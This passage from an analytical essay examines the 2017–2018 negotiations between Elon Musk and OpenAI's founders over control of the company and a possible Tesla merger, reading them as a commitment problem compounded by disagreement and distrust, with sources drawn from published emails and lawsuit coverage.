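The talks over OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 are a smaller case, but the surviving record is unusually frank. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory well behind Google, so this wasn't a handoff by the leader. Its founders were deciding whether to give control to co-founder Elon Musk, and later whether to merge with Tesla, the car company he ran. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails while Musk was suing it, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines these with others from the court case.

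By the summer of 2017, the founders agreed that OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power and that a for-profit company could help raise the money. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In August, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Musk that his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever seemed to have one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should start their own company.

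The two sides were closer on the eventual division of power than this suggests. In September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He imagined a board of perhaps 16 people, on which he would have about 25 per cent of the influence. Brockman and Sutskever also wanted power to spread after the first two or three years, but they doubted that Musk would let it happen.

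On 20 September, they told Musk so in an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They still believed that working with him gave them their best chance of success, and they offered to give up shares and personal control. But they feared that, as the company approached AGI, he would keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual.

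This is close to a textbook commitment problem. Brockman and Sutskever had a strong position in 2017 because OpenAI needed them, and they expected to lose that position as it succeeded. Musk could have promised to share power later, but by then they would have been unable to make him keep the promise. Better information about OpenAI's prospects wouldn't have helped, because they were worried about what would happen if it succeeded.

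Musk didn't trust them either. He replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he would be a fool giving them free money to create a start-up. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis said in October that Musk wanted two more board seats, a promise not to quit for some time and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff.

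Brockman's private notes from November suggest Musk had some reason to worry. Brockman didn't want to say he and Sutskever were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a B-corp was the kind of for-profit company they had in mind). They never accepted Musk's conditions. OpenAI presents this as honesty, and it may have been, but it also shows they weren't sure they would keep the promise he wanted.

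### When the argument turned to Google

Disagreement played a larger part in the next round. In November, Brockman and Sutskever hoped to raise money for an independent OpenAI, while Musk thought donors would "run to the hills" when they heard it needed $10 billion. Brockman's notes on the conversation include the line "one of the two of us is not based in reality". By then, Musk was arguing that a merger with Tesla was the only way to get enough money.

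On 31 January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy warned that the count was an imperfect measure because some companies didn't prioritize papers. Musk forwarded the email within the hour and wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google".

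Brockman replied that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers and measured itself by major demonstrations, such as beating top players at the video game Dota 2. He thought OpenAI had the most talented team in the field for its size and that the best future would come from a major expansion. Both men had the same conference figures, and Musk had received regular reports on OpenAI's work. They differed mainly over which evidence mattered and whether funding would come, so exchanging more data might not have resolved their disagreement.

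Their disagreement could have blocked a merger. Suppose control of a combined project was worth 100 points, and Musk thought he could get 70 by building AI at Tesla without the others. If he thought an independent OpenAI was worth nothing, he would expect his co-founders to accept any share of the remaining 30. But if they thought independence was worth 40, they would refuse even the full 30. No split of the 100 points could match both sides' fallbacks, which would add up to 110, even though Musk would see plenty of room for a deal.

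Control remained an obstacle too. The September email included the objection that Tesla's duty to its shareholders didn't match OpenAI's mission. In November, Sutskever didn't want to be locked into Tesla, and Brockman wrote that they preferred the non-profit to a merger. Even if they had shared Musk's view of Google, they would have had to trust him and Tesla with the result. Disagreement made the Tesla offer look worse, but it is hard to say whether agreement would have been enough for them to accept it.

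Musk left the board in February 2018. That December, he said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI had a 0 per cent chance of mattering in comparison with Google and its AI lab DeepMind, "Not 1%." The condition makes his forecast hard to judge, because OpenAI did change, setting up a for-profit arm in 2019 and raising billions. By the time of the 2026 trial, it was worth $852 billion, according to Scripps News' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*.

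The record comes largely from one side of a lawsuit. OpenAI chose which emails to publish on its website, and Musk's lawyers used parts of the same notes to argue that his co-founders had deceived him. The trial didn't settle who was right about 2017, because the jury dismissed the claims as untimely and the judge adopted that verdict, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

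In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever refused Musk's terms, even as they told him that working together offered the best chance of success. The sharpest dispute over whether OpenAI could compete alone came afterwards. The commitment problem was therefore enough to stop the first deal, while disagreement and distrust both stood in the way of the second. OpenAI's later success settled much of the argument about its prospects, but Musk didn't return. He started a rival company, xAI, in 2023, and by then OpenAI no longer needed his money.
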